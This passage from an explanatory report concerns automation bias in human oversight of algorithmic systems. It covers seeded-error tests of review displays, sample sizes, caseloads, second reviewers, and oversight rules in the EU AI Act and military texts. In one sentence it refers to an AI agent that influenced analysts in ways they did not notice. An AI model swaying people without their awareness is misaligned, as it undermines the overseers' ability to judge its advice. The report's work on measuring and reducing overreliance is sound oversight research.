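These results vary too much for a designer to assume that a countermeasure will work on a new task, so an agency should test its own display. It can randomly assign the system's future operators to one of two versions of the screen and give both groups the same cases and machine outputs. The cases need known answers, and some of the outputs must be deliberately wrong. The agency then compares the groups on overreliance, wrongful rejections, time per case and final accuracy. A third group working without the machine would show how well operators do alone.

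The errors planted to test reviewers should resemble the machine's real ones. Reviewers could do well on a test full of swapped digits and still miss most errors of principle.

The number of wrong outputs, not the total number of cases, determines how well the test can measure overreliance. Suppose operators accept 60% of wrong outputs with one display and 40% with the other. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each display needs

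n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6] / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94

cases with wrong advice. If 5% of outputs are wrong, that means 94 / 0.05 = 1,880 reviewed cases per display. Detecting a drop from 50% to 40% takes about 385 wrong outputs, or 7,700 cases.

This calculation treats every answer as independent. In practice, one operator may trust the machine every time and another almost never, so ten answers from one person provide less information than one answer each from ten people. If each operator judges k wrong outputs and ρ measures how alike one person's answers are, from 0 to 1, the required number grows by a factor called the design effect:

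D = 1 + (k − 1) × ρ.

Beck and colleagues planned for a design effect of 1.25, but it can be much larger. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, unwarned participants followed 35% of wrong suggestions on average, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points between people. If everyone had been equally likely to follow each wrong suggestion, the standard deviation over ten pictures would have been about 15 points. The ratio of the variances, (39/15)², gives a design effect of nearly 7.

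| Design effect | Wrong outputs needed per display | Operators, with ten wrong outputs each | Cases reviewed, if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 118 | 12 | 2,360 |
| 2.8 (ρ = 0.2) | 263 | 27 | 5,260 |
| 7 | 658 | 66 | 13,160 |

Adding operators helps more than giving the same few people more cases. Raising the error rate to 20% would cut the workload to a quarter, but operators who see frequent errors may become more careful than they are in ordinary work.

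The agency should decide before the test how it will weigh the results. Suppose a new display lowers the share of wrong recommendations that operators accept from 60% to 40%, but raises the share of correct ones they reject from 3% to 5%. In 1,000 cases with 50 errors, operators accept 10 fewer wrong recommendations and reject 19 more correct ones. Accuracy falls by 0.9 percentage points, but the display is an improvement if accepting an error does more than 1.9 times the harm of rejecting good advice. If the display also adds 20 seconds per case, the 1,000 cases take about five and a half hours longer.

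### Seeding errors in live work

Running such a test in simulation removes its main danger, that someone will act on a planted error. In live work, a false "high risk" score could send an investigator to a family, and a false "low risk" score could leave a child in danger. Even if the agency stops the decision in time, the false score may stay in a file that another official reads later. Operators who know that errors are planted in live work may also dismiss a real alarm as a test.

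In a simulation, researchers can control the number and kind of errors, as Buçinca and colleagues did in their experiment with meals, without harming anyone outside it. But operators know they are in a simulation, and may check more carefully because someone is watching or less carefully because nothing is at stake. An hour-long session also cannot reproduce a year of routine work.

A compromise is to put closed cases with altered outputs into the normal queue and have the system discard the resulting decisions. Dror's fingerprint examiners received test material this way, as part of their casework. This method still takes staff time away from real cases, and it suits work on files better than live calls. An agency could begin with a simulation and add closed cases later to see whether operators become less careful.

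### Caseload, second reviewers and refusal

A good display does little for an operator who has no time to read it. The simplest protection is to limit caseload. If a proper check takes five minutes, an operator should have no more than 12 cases an hour, and an agency that wants more decisions has to hire more people or accept that some decisions will go unchecked.

A minimum review time is easier to enforce but less useful, because a timer doesn't ensure that reviewers look at the right evidence. Beck's participants spent an average of 55 seconds per screen, whether they got it right or wrong.

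A second reviewer helps most if they have not seen the machine's output or the first reviewer's answer. Suppose 1,000 cases include 50 wrong outputs, of which the first reviewer accepts 20. A second reviewer who is right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, will disagree with 16 of those 20. They will also disagree with about 190 of the 950 right outputs, so someone must settle 206 disagreements to catch 16 errors. That may be worth the effort before a military strike or an arrest, but it is hard to justify for routine tax audits.

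If operators record their own judgment before they see the machine's, the agency can count how often the advice corrects a mistake and how often it causes one. These records can also show influence that operators don't notice, like that of Anthropic's agent on the analysts. Keeping them takes time, and they can backfire if managers use them to question only the operators who overruled the machine.

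Operators also need the authority to refuse a recommendation and the knowledge to use that authority. Boeing's design philosophy gives the pilot final authority, and pilots could override the stabilising software it added to the 737 Max. But Boeing had not explained the change well, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Authority also means little if a refusal counts against an officer's quota. Most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, so more freedom to refuse does not guarantee better decisions. Operators therefore need to learn how their refusals turned out.

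### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces, the article also generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Governments can exempt police and border authorities from this two-person check if they consider it disproportionate.

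Most of these duties do not apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amendment postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The amendment left the oversight requirements unchanged, Mills adds. The law will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", though she objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems.

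The legal requirements on automation bias are vague. Vicente and Matute point out that current legislation does not define adequate supervision or the skills that supervisors need. Article 14 sets no maximum overreliance rate and does not prescribe a test with seeded errors. A supplier might try to satisfy the duty of awareness with a general warning, but people given such a warning in Vicente and Matute's third experiment still followed 32% of wrong suggestions.

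The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. For these, the main international text is the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. *What is Human in Judgment?* quotes its provision that states should train personnel to understand the limits of these systems and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". The provision relies on training, whose effect the West Point study could not isolate, and does not mention displays, defaults or caseloads.

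The 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and calls for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. But it governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so software that only proposes targets for people to approve can fall outside it, even if they approve nearly everything.

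A provisional text from the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, dated May 2025, has broader wording. It would have states "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", but does not specify the measures. To detect the bias, a military would have to know how often its operators accept wrong outputs, which it can learn only by testing them on cases where it already knows the answer.
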